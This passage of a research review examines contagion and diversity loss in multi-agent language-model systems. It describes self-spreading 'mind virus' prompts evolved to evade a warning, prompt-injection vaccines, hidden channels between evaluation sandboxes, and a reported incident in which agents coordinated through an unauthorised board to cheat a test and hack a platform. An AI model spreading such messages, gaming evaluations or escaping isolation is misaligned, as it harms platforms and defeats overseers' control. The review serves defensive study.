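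Vaccination barely reduced the agents' acceptance of requests. The largest drop was 1.6 percentage points, or three requests out of 180. An example may do less damage than an instruction because it shows the agent what an attack looks like, whereas "beware of suspicious messages" leaves the agent to decide what is suspicious. Peigné and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The timing of the two experiments may also have favoured the vaccines. In the safety experiment, the attack came after only two messages, so the false memory made up much of what the targeted agent remembered. In the willingness experiment, the agent also had seven real messages in its history, which may have weakened the vaccine's influence. The study may therefore have measured the vaccines' protection when their influence was strong, and their side effect on willingness when it was weaker. Launching the attack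 after seven messages would test this and show whether the protection lasts.

All six tasks concern toxic or hazardous subjects, so they resemble harmful requests more closely than most unusual ideas do. The instructions might cause fewer refusals of a surprising but plainly safe research proposal. Safeguards other than written instructions can also reject many harmless requests. In preliminary tests for *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), Llama Guard, a separate model that screens requests for safety, rejected 47.2 per cent of a set of harmless tasks for agents.

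### Ideas that spread by persuasion

Papadopoulos and colleagues study "mind viruses", ideas or goals that lead an agent to pass them on. Their first setting is a team of six coding agents that share files, take jobs from a common queue and send each other private messages. One agent starts out infected and can only send messages. Its system prompt contains the idea and the drive to spread it. The researchers had a language model rewrite these prompts over several generations and kept the versions that spread best.

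Each agent keeps a private memory file. At the end of a run, the agent learns that its context (the text it is working from) will be wiped, and it gets one last turn to write down what matters to it. A judge model then scores the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning the agent clearly advocates the idea, counts as infection. The test depends on the agent writing things down. DeepSeek V3.2 recorded no trace of one idea in its file, apparently because it handled the file poorly, so the score may not show whether the idea had influenced it.

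Two of the ideas, concern for the welfare of whales and of AI systems, were mostly benign. The other two were the supremacy of one country and of AI over humans. Benign ideas generally spread more easily. In one run, much of a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted the concern for whales and began designing software to translate whale calls. This did no harm in the usual sense, and an inspector like the one in Cowpox would probably have let it pass. But agents that should have been doing separate coding jobs were all pursuing the same unrelated project.

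The second setting, the virus chain, represents a large network in which agents meet briefly. Two agents exchange messages for ten turns each, and then their contexts are wiped. Only their files remain, including one that defines each agent's character and becomes part of its system prompt at the next meeting. An agent that is still infected then meets a new agent. If an infected agent converts each partner with probability p, the idea spreads exponentially when each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents.

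The researchers also used this setting to test mind viruses that call for an action, ranging from saving an advertisement to deleting files. Carriers that had stored the message in their character file converted 55 per cent of their partners, so the number of carriers would grow if each met two partners. Carriers that had stored it elsewhere converted 17 per cent, so each would need to meet six.

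Harmfulness did less to stop a message from spreading when the message disguised it. No harmful ideology spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in the chain, but all four action messages did, because they presented the action as useful maintenance or a shared tradition. The table compares the models with the clearest results in both settings.

| Model | AI welfare, coding team | AI supremacy, coding team | Action messages, chain |
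|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spread | Immune | Immune |
| GPT-5.4 | Spread | Immune | About as susceptible as Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Spread | Immune | Susceptible |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Susceptible | Susceptible |

Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the message was already in its character file, and it warned its partner instead of passing the message on. Gemini 3.1 Pro also strongly resisted the action messages, though less when its character file was empty. The attacker had somewhat of an advantage in this comparison on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, because the researchers evolved their messages on these two models.

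Some of the ideas also changed as they spread across many agents. Agents kept passing along one message about American dominance, but it gradually became advice about the kind of computer they were running on. The messages that stayed intact usually contained instructions to copy them word for word. The messages copied most faithfully were therefore also the most likely to leave every agent with the same text.

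### A one-paragraph warning

The warning, placed at the end of the character file, tells the agent that some other agents carry self-spreading patterns of thought, which it should recognise and help to stop. It also gives a simple rule that if the agent is asked to do something and pass the request on, it should treat the request as a mind virus and refuse.

In the chain, this warning paragraph stopped the action messages completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve messages that could get past it on Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, none had spread beyond the first new agent. In rare cases, that agent carried out the action but still refused to pass the message on. This is much stronger evidence that the warning works than a test against messages written without it in mind, though a different attack method might still succeed.

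The researchers report testing the warning only in the chain and only against action messages, so its effect on ideologies and on the coding team is unknown. Ideologies would be a harder test, because an agent can pick up an enthusiasm from friendly conversation without an explicit request to spread it.

A warning also works only if the agent makes a decision. *AgentWorm* (2026) tests written security instructions at three levels of strictness and describes an installation route that bypasses them by changing a configuration file the agent trusts. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a similar shortcut in a small social network for agents, where an installation script overwrote the character file directly.

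Without that shortcut, none of their messages spread through this network beyond the first agent to adopt them. The researchers attribute this partly to agents trusting posts less than direct messages, and partly to the many unrelated posts, which led infected agents to write diluted versions of the messages. The second factor suggests that a varied environment can slow contagion, but both factors were present at once, so the experiment does not show how much variety contributed.

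### What the two studies count as a cost

Peigné and colleagues count refused tasks, but they acknowledge that compliance is an imperfect stand-in for collaboration and suggest measuring what the whole team achieves. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that the warning blocked infection almost perfectly, but not whether warned agents cooperated less on ordinary work or rejected useful ideas along with harmful ones.

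Its rule could easily catch legitimate messages. "Switch to the new file format and tell anyone who joins the project" asks an agent to do something and pass it on, as do many bug reports and security alerts. Even the cure that warned agents pass to infected ones breaks the rule if it asks them to warn others. But the rule names a specific feature, while the laboratory's instructions tell agents to beware of anything suspicious. A warned agent might accept nearly all of the laboratory's unusual tasks, since they don't include a request to pass them on, and still handle team announcements badly.

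The warning seems to influence agents in ways that go beyond its wording. After a warned agent cured its partner, the partner wrote new principles into its character file, including to "prefer skepticism over efficiency". Those principles would shape its later meetings, including ones with no attack. Immunity that spreads by persuasion may therefore make agents' attitudes more alike, even if it doesn't lead them to discuss the same topic.

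Neither study measures diversity, an omission common in the field. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, groups their drawbacks into extra computation, poor compatibility with existing systems, the need for human intervention, and reduced ability to do tasks. None of these categories covers a loss of diversity among agents.

### Fewer takeovers or the same refusals

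Agents can collaborate more while their work becomes less diverse. The agents that took up the whale project collaborated eagerly, but their work lost its variety. Agents that refused every request from each other would collaborate badly but might still work in quite different ways.

A warning could preserve variety by keeping any one idea from taking over. If it had worked on the whale enthusiasts, they would presumably have carried on with their separate jobs. But a warning could also reduce variety by giving every agent the same reasons to refuse. This would affect unusual ideas most, because they often need several agents to accept them in turn. If a proposal needs three agents to accept it, and each decides independently and accepts it as often as agents accepted the laboratory's unusual tasks, it succeeds 66 per cent of the time with no defence, 67 per cent with active vaccines and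 14 per cent with passive instructions.

The existing laboratory data could show whether agents refuse the same tasks. With active instructions, the August version of GPT-4o accepted 30 of 180 requests. All 30 agents may have accepted the same task and refused the other five, or different agents may have accepted different tasks. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, but only the first would mean that the agents had all come to allow the same tasks.

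The useful figure is how much more often agents agree than chance would predict, with and without the defence. The raw agreement rate would be misleading because it also depends on how often each agent accepts requests. Two agents that each accept 87 per cent of requests independently will make the same decision 78 per cent of the time. If each accepts 52 per cent, this falls to 50 per cent, even though their judgement is no more varied.

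To test how the warning affects the team's ideas, researchers could give the coding agents a problem with several good solutions and have them work on it with and without the warning. Some runs would have no planted idea, some a harmless distraction like the whales, and some a useful idea, such as a fix for a bug that affects every agent. For each run, the researchers would record the quality of the code, the number of agents that adopted the planted idea, and the effective number of different approaches.

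If warned teams used fewer approaches than unwarned teams when no idea was planted, the warning itself would be making agents alike. If they kept more approaches than unwarned teams when given the distraction, the warning would be protecting variety. Including the useful idea, a bug fix, guards against a misleading result, because a team whose agents all rejected the fix might look varied while every member kept the same bug. Half of the runs with the fix should include a request to pass it on, since warned agents are told to treat such requests as attacks.

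## Limiting which agents can communicate

Vaccines and warnings change how an agent treats the messages it receives. A defender can also change the contact structure, which determines which agents can send content to which others. In the paired-chat simulation, any agent can meet any other, so a virus sample can reach a new host in a single chat. With fewer links, harmful content and the shared habits that make agents alike would both have fewer routes to spread. Limiting contact might therefore reduce both contagion and homogenisation, but it would also limit the exchange of useful information.

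### How one agent's preferences shift another's

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) tested part of this idea on three agents that judge each other's work. The agents spread a harmless preference for one way of reasoning, so the experiment is more informative about homogenisation than about attacks.

All three agents run on the same model, DeepSeek-chat. Each has five strategies for answering a task: working step by step, answering directly, drawing an analogy, breaking the problem into parts, and citing evidence. How often an agent uses a strategy is based on that strategy's weight. In every round, the agent answers a task twice with different strategies, and an evaluator picks the better answer. The winning strategy's weight rises by 8 per cent and the losing one's falls by 4 per cent, then the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. One agent's evaluation prompt favours structured answers, another's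 favours evidence, and the third's is neutral.

Liu measures the influence of an evaluator by how far the other agent's weights move over 20 rounds:

contagion coefficient = ‖w_after − w_before‖ / ‖w_before‖

Here w is the list of five weights. A separate number, the preference collapse index, describes how concentrated the weights are:

preference collapse index = (standard deviation of the weights) / (mean of the weights)

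It is 0 when all five weights are equal, and would be 2 if one strategy had all the weight. If an agent starts with equal weights, its contagion coefficient and its final preference collapse index are the same number.

The coefficients between pairs of agents averaged between 0.14 and 0.30. To test a chain, Liu had one agent evaluate a second for 20 rounds, then had the second evaluate a third and the third evaluate the first. In the original run the coefficients were 0.254, 0.113 and 0.191. Their product is 0.0055, and the average product over four runs with different random seeds was 0.0126. Liu concludes that a preference almost disappears after three links.

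When all three agents were connected, each received the answers of the other two. The entropy of the agents' weights fell by 0.014 to 0.026 from a maximum of 1.609, which left them about as concentrated as an agent that uses one strategy 28 per cent of the time and each of the other four 18 per cent. The preference collapse index rose by 0.203. Liu ran this test only once.

### Did the extra links matter?

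Liu takes these results to show that the same agents suppress a preference in a chain and amplify it when fully connected. But the two tests use different measures. The chain result is a product of coefficients below 1, which shrinks with every link whatever the agents do. The coefficients also measure only how far the weights moved, so the product does not show that the third agent moved towards the first one's preference. It is also not obvious how a preference would pass along the chain, since the update rule changes how an agent answers tasks, not how it judges other agents' answers.

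Another of Liu's experiments allows a fairer comparison, because it reports entropy for an agent with a single evaluator. That agent finished at 1.577, while the fully connected agents finished between about 1.583 and 1.595, so one link concentrated an agent's strategies slightly more than two did. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they don't support the claim that full connection made this concentration worse.

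A more basic problem is that any positive influence in a fully connected group crosses the threshold for amplification. Liu puts the coefficients in a matrix, with one row and one column per agent and ones on the diagonal, and computes its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that preferences build up across the network. But if every coefficient between different agents is g, the spectral radius for three agents is 1 + 2g, so even a negligible influence of g = 0.001 gives 1.002. Liu acknowledges that the criterion is "nearly tautological" and recommends removing the ones from the diagonal in future work.

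Removing the ones reverses the result. The spectral radius is then 0.39 for the three DeepSeek agents and 0.30 for a group of three different models. Both are well below the threshold of 1 that Liu proposes for the corrected matrix, so neither group would count as amplifying preferences, although Liu writes that the classification is unchanged.

It is also unclear how much of the movement comes from the evaluators. When Liu replaced them with coin flips, the weights still drifted, with an average coefficient of 0.169, compared with 0.149 for the real evaluators. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.589). An earlier passage reports 0.134 for coin flips and 0.202 for real evaluators, and that difference was not significant either (p = 0.180). Three links of coin flips at 0.169 would give a product of 0.0048, close to the 0.0055 in Liu's original chain.

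Liu argues that the whole matrix still separates preference from noise, because the coin flips gave a spectral radius of only about 1.19. But six equal coefficients of 0.169, the reported average, would give a spectral radius of 1.34, and Liu's other matrices all roughly follow the 1 + 2g rule. At 1.34, the coin flips would score higher than the group of different models.

### More evaluators, less influence

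Liu's largest effect came from adding links. Replacing a single evaluator with a majority vote of three cut the contagion coefficient by 68.9 per cent on average over four runs. In the original run, the coefficient was 0.264 with one evaluator, 0.121 with two and 0.073 with three.

The evaluators had almost identical preferences, with cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, so Liu attributes the reduction to averaging, not to diversity among them. Averaging is probably not the whole explanation, because by Liu's rule it should divide the influence by the square root of the number of evaluators, a reduction of only 42 per cent with three. The final coefficient is also below the drift from coin flips, even though a majority vote still picks a winner and moves the weights in every round. Chance may have played a part, or the votes may have balanced the strategies in a way Liu does not describe.

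If the effect is real, how an agent combines the messages it receives matters more than how many links it has. An agent that acts only when most of its contacts agree could be harder to influence than one with a single contact. This rule would help against one compromised contact, but not once most of the contacts carry the same content.

Liu also ran a pilot on ten coding problems, using three different models. The models succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts before the chain and 9 of 30 afterwards, so there is no sign that this much convergence harmed their work. The study had only three agents and a weak signal, so it does not establish whether contact structure affects larger groups.

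### Full discussion and blind drafts

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* has much more data. For each setting, the researchers ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 machine-learning topics, usually with three agents, and collected one research proposal per discussion. They computed the Vendi Score of the 50 proposals on each topic and averaged the scores. The average measures variety between discussions, not between the agents in one discussion.

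In the full-history structure, the agents speak in turn and each sees everything the others have written. In the blind-first structure, based on the nominal group technique for human meetings, each agent writes alone in the first round, before any discussion. In the subgroup structure, the agents split into new random groups every round and see only their own group's messages. A leader then reads the most recent rounds and writes the proposal. A standard discussion served as a baseline.

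The table gives the average Vendi Score for the settings that allow a direct comparison.

| Model and personas | Full history | Blind first round | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 | unclear |
| DeepSeek-V3, first-year PhD students | 2.24 | 2.20 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.1, experts from different fields | 2.82 | 2.53 | 1.66 |

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* concludes that designs preserving independence, including blind writing, consistently give more diversity, but its results do not always favour blind writing. On GPT-5.1, blind writing beat the standard discussion by 0.87, or 3.9 standard deviations, but full visibility did better still. Among the senior researchers on DeepSeek-V3, full visibility beat blind writing on all 20 topics, by an average of 2.2 standard deviations. Among the PhD students, the difference between the two could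 be due to chance, and the standard discussion scored higher than both.

The senior researchers' standard discussion on DeepSeek-V3 is hard to rank because the paper gives it two incompatible scores. One table lists 3.09, which would put it above blind writing, but another comparison implies 1.66, which would put it far below. The 1.66 matches the score reported for GPT-5.1, so two sets of results may have been mixed up.

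Blind writing may protect variety within a session rather than the variety across sessions shown in the table. In the round-by-round analysis, blind-first discussions started out the most diverse, as expected when agents cannot copy each other. But three agents on the same model may write much the same three drafts in every session, which would make the final proposals similar across sessions. A long open discussion has more chances to arrive at an unusual proposal. The study does not test this explanation, and the two structures also differ in when the leader speaks, so visibility may not be the only cause of the gap.

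The results for subgroups are also mixed. Their diversity rose midway through the discussion, and they kept the highest rate of critical replies in the second half, as rated by a judge model. With another model, o1-mini, splitting the agents into subgroups reduced the diversity of the proposals.

Comparing group sizes also helps to show whether links cause sameness. The average Vendi Score rose from 3.09 to 3.32 as groups grew from three agents to seven, even though the number of possible pairs rose from three to 21. Each discussion produced one proposal whatever its size, so there is no reason to expect the variety of 50 proposals to grow in proportion to the number of agents. The fall in the score per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, which the researchers emphasise, is therefore misleading.

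Separation also has a limit. The 50 discussions on a topic never exchanged a message, yet their proposals had an effective number of only two or three. Sharing a topic makes proposals more alike and so lowers the effective number, but contact between discussions cannot be the cause. Cutting links does not reduce similarity caused by a shared model. The usual remedy for that is to mix models.

### A chain and a full network

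A small example shows how having fewer links can limit contagion, and the drawback of doing so. Four agents are connected either in a chain, with three links, or in a full network, with six. A message starts with one agent, which in the chain is the agent at one end. Each agent that has the message gets one chance to pass it along each of its links. The table shows the average share of the other three agents that receive it.

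| Chance of passing the message along a link | Chain | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 29% | 75% |
| 90 per cent | 81% | 99.8% |

Suppose the message is a distraction, like the whale project, and every agent that receives it drops its own approach to the task. If each link has a 50 per cent chance of passing the message on, the group keeps an average of 3.1 different approaches in the chain and 1.75 in the full network. The chain therefore reduces both contagion and homogenisation. But if the message is the fix for a bug that all four agents share, most agents in the chain would, on average, still have the bug.

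The chain works better if the agents can partly tell good messages from bad. If they pass on useful messages 90 per cent of the time and harmful ones 50 per cent of the time, moving from the full network to the chain cuts the reach of harmful messages by 46 percentage points and that of useful ones by 19. Each extra link gives another agent a chance to reject the message, so a modest difference in how often agents pass on the two kinds compounds with distance. Limiting contact should therefore complement warnings and other defences that make agents more selective.

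Without that selectivity, a chain offers only weak protection. The harmful instruction in the chemistry laboratory passed through three links, although in the social network in *Mind Viruses*, no message spread by persuasion alone got beyond the first agent it persuaded.

The example also allows only one attempt per link. If agents keep the message and keep trying, it eventually reaches everyone in either structure. The chain only delays it, though the delay can be long. In a chain of 128 agents, an outbreak that starts with one agent can spread to at most two more per round, one in each direction, so it needs at least 64 rounds to reach them all. An outbreak that doubles every round needs seven. Defenders could use the delay to find the source, but an urgent correction would travel just as slowly.

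### Isolation in practice

Some agents have no reason to communicate. When a developer tests many copies of a model on separate tasks, each copy should work alone, because shared answers would spoil the test. Isolating the copies doesn't block any interaction that anyone wants, but the developer still has to make sure the isolation works.

Limits on which agents could communicate failed at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the company's agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

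The Redwood investigator, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on their test, and they then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. According to figures from the investigation cited in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

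A single shared board can undo the benefits of a sparse contact structure. Connecting 1,200 agents directly would take about 719,000 separate links, but a board they can all read and write to has much the same effect. A developer who counted only the intended links would miss every connection made through the board.

*Collective Loss of Control*, a paper from Tencent Zhuque Lab, suggests that a hidden channel may have spread the location of the board the agents shared, but notes that they could also have found it independently or through material they had in common. To see whether hidden channels are plausible, the paper examines 14 publicly documented set-ups for running AI agents, most of them used for evaluation.

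The researchers found that separate environments are not always isolated from each other. In the default configuration of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, two containers (self-contained software environments) joined the same internal network. The researchers started a small service in one container and used the other to read three newly generated markers from it. When they switched off the second container's network access, the transfer failed, but the container could still run its own programs.

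Tests that share a website and user accounts may let one agent leave text where another will find it, even if the two never run at the same time. In the scoring system of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, two attempts at the same task could share a workspace, so one could overwrite the other's files. Some designs kept runs apart. Harbor, another tool for running agents, gives each session its own network, and the same kind of direct transfer failed there. One customer-service test creates a fresh copy of its data for every trial.

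The audit shows that information could pass between these environments, but it does not show that agents had used the channels. The researchers gave the receiving container the sending container's address and ran the transfer without any AI model. They did not inspect OpenAI's private systems, so the findings cannot explain the July incident.

An open channel is dangerous only if agents act on what comes through it. In one experiment, four models received unfinished work in which an earlier agent was about to take a prohibited action, and were told to continue it. Across 20 scenarios, they took the prohibited action in 40 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. Direct requests for the same action succeeded 5 to 45 percentage points less often. Each model attempted each scenario only once per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the large gap from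 normal tasks suggests that agents that rarely start harmful work may readily continue it.

There is therefore a strong case for closing such channels between agents with separate tasks. Some tasks need internet access, but giving each run its own network can block direct contact between agents without cutting off that access. Agents also need separate copies of shared websites and accounts, or stricter permissions on them.

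Blocking contagion trades off against diversity and useful exchange when agents are supposed to work together. In the chemistry laboratory, Atlas has to tell Deng which experiments to run. Cutting that link would have blocked the harmful instruction at its last step, but also stopped the ordinary research. Designers could instead remove rarely used links, delay some exchanges until the agents have written their own drafts, or require several agents to confirm a dangerous action. Each choice also holds back some useful messages, and neither Liu nor the idea-generation study measured how many.

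## Whether mixed models and personas keep agents different

Designers who want agents to differ from the start usually mix models or give the agents different personas. Agents drift towards behaving alike even when there is no attack and no defence, so either method has to counteract that drift.

### Conversations that stay narrow on their own

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, left groups of three agents to talk with no topic, task or roles. The agents in a group all ran on one model and could draw on recent messages and a searchable memory of older ones. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with three runs of 1,000 rounds each. They computed one embedding for every ten rounds of text and used two main measures:

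within-run diversity = 1 − sim(current interval, first interval)

cross-run diversity = 1 − (average sim between separate runs at the same interval)

Within-run diversity measures how far a conversation has moved from its starting point, and cross-run diversity measures how much the content of separate runs of the same system differs.

Both stayed low. Over the last 500 rounds, conversations were on average only 0.19 away from their first ten rounds, and they had stopped moving further. But vocabulary kept growing. A running count of different words can never fall, but in the last 200 rounds agents used 0.70 new words per 100, twice the rate expected from random draws with the same word frequencies. Judging by vocabulary alone would therefore have suggested that variety was increasing.

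"Collapse" is a strong word for the within-run result. That measure starts at zero by definition, rises and levels off, so a low plateau shows that the conversation stayed near its start, not that its range shrank. The evidence of shrinking comes from other measures. In a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, the effective number of topics per interval fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. The Vendi Score, scaled to a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.72 to 0.70.

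Human discussions move further from their starting point than agent discussions do. Kong and colleagues gave six questions from Reddit to groups of agents and compared the results with an equal amount of text from the original threads. The human threads averaged a distance of 0.51 from their opening, against 0.37 for the agents, and the human threads' Vendi Score was more than twice as high. Reddit threads have many more than three contributors, which would favour the humans. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the difference in distance only from 0.14 to 0.13, but it cut the difference in Vendi Score by more than a quarter.

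Contact between agents may not be necessary for this effect. A single agent that kept reading its own output also drifted from its starting point and then slowed down. Kong and colleagues suspect this happens because language models generate each word based on the words before it. When they replayed transcripts through Llama 3, a small open model, parts of the network that continue earlier patterns grew somewhat stronger over the conversation. The mechanism is plausible, but they did not test whether switching those parts off would restore variety.

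### What thirteen interventions changed

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. They changed the prompts and personas, added agents, mixed models, altered the memory and inserted unrelated text every 30 rounds. They also tried models with fewer safety restrictions and reduced one model's tendency to agree with others. None of these reliably increased either kind of diversity.

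The table shows the interventions with the clearest published figures. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word.

| Intervention | Model | Within-run diversity | Cross-run diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0 to 2 | Phi-4 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.45 → 0.02 |
| Temperature raised from 0 to 2 | GPT-4-mini | 0.11 → 0.03 | 0.27 → 0.04 |
| Word choice steered away from recent messages | Llama 3 8B | 0.14 → 0.11 | 0.21 → 0.11 |
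| Training that rewards diversity | Qwen-7B | +0.09, not significant | +0.26 |

The higher temperature increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but both diversity scores fell almost to zero. The agents probably hadn't begun to agree. Very random text is likely to have nearly the same average embedding in every interval, so these measures can't distinguish it from repetition.

Training for diversity was the only intervention that significantly increased cross-run diversity, but it did so because the agents ended up repeating nonsense that differed from run to run. Within-run diversity rose by 0.40 from the first interval but by 0.09 from the second, because most of the increase was an early jump.

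Mixing GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 in one group did not improve the scores, but this is weaker evidence against mixing than it seems. Both measures pool the words of all three agents, so a group whose members held three different views throughout could score no higher than a group that always agreed. The test could therefore miss the main benefit expected of mixing. There were also only three runs. In the standard set-up, a cross-run score from three runs had an average standard error of 0.07, which implies about 0.09 for the difference between two conditions, so a real improvement of 0.1 could easily have gone undetected.

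Kong and colleagues found more encouraging evidence for mixing models. They trained a classifier to recognise which model had written a message. After long conversations, it still gave the correct model an average probability between 0.72 and 0.99, where guessing would give 0.20. This suggests that separate groups running on different models would stay distinguishable, at least in style. Each conversation used only one model, so the result doesn't show that models stay distinct when they talk to each other.

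### How this affects the case against a defence

Healthy agents also drift towards sameness, so a study needs a benign baseline to attribute lost diversity to a defence. Even then, comparing the defended system only with the baseline at the same round can hide how much diversity has been lost over time. The scatter of the chats in Ma and colleagues' baseline fell by 42 per cent between rounds 4 and 64. A defended system with 90 per cent of the baseline's scatter at round 64 would therefore have only 53 per cent of the scatter that the baseline had at round 4. The defence would have caused a small part of that loss, but users would still have a much less varied system.

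A defence that deletes memories may also reduce diversity. When Kong and colleagues removed the long-term memory of GPT-4-mini agents, both kinds of diversity fell. This is weak evidence, from one model and three runs, but it is a reason to test any such defence on healthy agents too.

### Agreement in working teams

Agents that share a task have good reasons to agree, so falling variety is harder to interpret. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied panels of agents that score a piece of work over five rounds. After each round, the agents receive an update based on what the panel said. The researchers define three measures:

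- **Conformity:** the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next.
- **Polarisation:** the average score moves closer to the nearer end of the scale.
- **Inertia:** the average score changes less than it did in the previous round.

Four reviewers scoring on a scale from 1 to 5 could show all three:

| Round | Scores | Variance | Distance of average from nearer end | Change in average |
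|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.25 | 1.50 | – |
| 2 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In most of the experiments, the variance fell to about half its initial value or less. Average scores drifted towards an extreme by up to half a point, and the last change was typically less than a fifth of the first. All three trends appeared in code review, hiring and peer review, although the drift towards an extreme was weak in hiring.

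A successful discussion would produce the same figures, because if the work is good and the sceptics come to see why, their scores will converge, rise and settle. Interpreting the measures therefore requires evidence about whether the panel converged on the right answer, and the three applications provide different amounts of it.

In the coding test, one agent wrote programs for 280 tasks designed to elicit security flaws, and four others reviewed them for security, efficiency, correctness and readability. Revision reduced the overall flaw rate by up to 50 per cent. But among programs that the panel rated ready to deploy, some flaws became more common over the rounds, including one that lets an attacker redirect users to another website. Several models missed the same kinds of flaw. Rising scores explain part of the increase, since a more lenient panel approves more flawed programs even if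 the code is no worse. Users would still receive more approved code with those flaws.

The hiring test comes closest to testing for contagion. Ganesh and colleagues created 8,000 résumés from 200 originals, varying only details such as hobbies and languages that hint at gender and ethnicity. They gave one of four evaluators biased instructions for two rounds. The other evaluators' scores became biased too, and the bias remained after the instructions were removed. On one model, the same instructions had more effect in early rounds than in later ones, as one would expect if opinions become harder to change.

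The bias may have lasted because the biased arguments were still in the panel's shared record. If so, deleting those messages would help, just as an agent in the paired-chat simulation has to delete the virus sample after its sender has recovered. Ganesh and colleagues do not report testing this.

In the peer-review test, agents scored 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The differences in scores between research areas widened over the rounds, and the models tended to favour the same areas. This could be growing prejudice, but papers in some areas may have been weaker, and discussion may have made that clearer. The coding and hiring results are stronger because each test has an independent standard. The coding test uses a program that detects security flaws, and the hiring test uses résumés with matching qualifications.

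### Random variation and mixed panels

Ganesh and colleagues ran every experiment ten times with different random seeds. The scores and programs varied between runs, but the three trends and the resulting harms recurred. Rerunning a system therefore changes its outputs but does not remove its shared blind spots.

They also tested 16 mixed set-ups and concluded that mixing models gave no noticeable benefit. Only four of these, all in hiring, put different models on the same panel. In the six coding set-ups, one model wrote the code and another played all four reviewers. In the six peer-review set-ups, one model played all three reviewers while other models played the author and the chair, so conformity among the reviewers was still between copies of one model.

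The hiring set-ups are a fairer test. Each of the four evaluators ran on a different model, and the bias still spread no matter which one received the biased instructions. This is good evidence that mixing models does not prevent bias from spreading, but mixing might still reduce the spread. Four set-ups on one task are too few to tell.

Mixed models could fail in this way because their errors overlap, as comparisons of models that never communicate have also found. In the coding test, several models approved programs with the same flaws, so replacing one of these reviewers with another would not catch them. A designer should therefore measure models' errors on the task in question and choose models whose errors differ, instead of assuming that models from different developers make different errors.

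### Persona collapse

Personas are easier to add than extra models, since one model can play any number of characters. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how different these characters are. They wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight models play them. Each persona answered a 44-question personality test, judged 131 moral scenarios and introduced itself, all without interacting with other personas.

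The researchers treat each persona's 44 answers as a point in space and compare these points with the answers of 2,058 Americans. Coverage is the share of those people who have a simulated persona nearby, relative to the distance to their closest human neighbours. Uniformity measures whether the points clump together, and is near 0.5 for natural scatter and near 1 for tight clusters. Complexity estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in.

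| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Most of the models produced a few clusters of similar characters, which Xiao and colleagues call persona collapse. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model tuned for role-play, gave the middle answer 84 per cent of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers had more complexity than people's but very low coverage, so they varied without resembling human answers. Much of that variety was also noise, because three introductions of the same persona differed almost as much as introductions of different personas.

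As the number of personas rose from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity improved little and the clustering got worse. Training a model for role-play reduced coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 in one model family and from 0.64 to 0.56 in another, where a further stage of training reduced it to 0.38.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that models exaggerate differences between personas. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each trait, and in the models that followed these levels most closely, the high and low groups were more than six standard deviations apart. They compare this with differences between groups of people, which are typically below 0.5. That comparison is unfair, because groups such as men and women are not defined by their level of the trait. If a trait is normally distributed, the gap between the top and bottom thirds of people is about four standard deviations. A gap of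 more than six is still an exaggeration, but a much smaller one than they suggest.

The results also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B had the least complexity on the personality test and the most on the moral scenarios. A population that looks varied on one questionnaire may therefore be uniform in its actual work.

The number of personas in a multi-agent system is therefore a poor guide to how many distinct kinds of agent it has. If 128 characters behave like a few types, the system has little variety before any attack or defence, and high entropy retention would show only that the defence preserved what little there was. Personas can still be useful for diagnosing infection, because that requires only that they retrieve different items, not that they match the range of human personalities.

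Personas also seem to add little diversity to long conversations. Kong and colleagues gave agents detailed biographies of three scholars and found no increase in diversity within or across runs. The evidence on persona collapse comes mostly from small open models, and Xiao and colleagues tested no general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Larger models may play more varied characters, although the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had lower coverage and complexity than the 4-billion-parameter one.

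### Does mixing models slow contagion?

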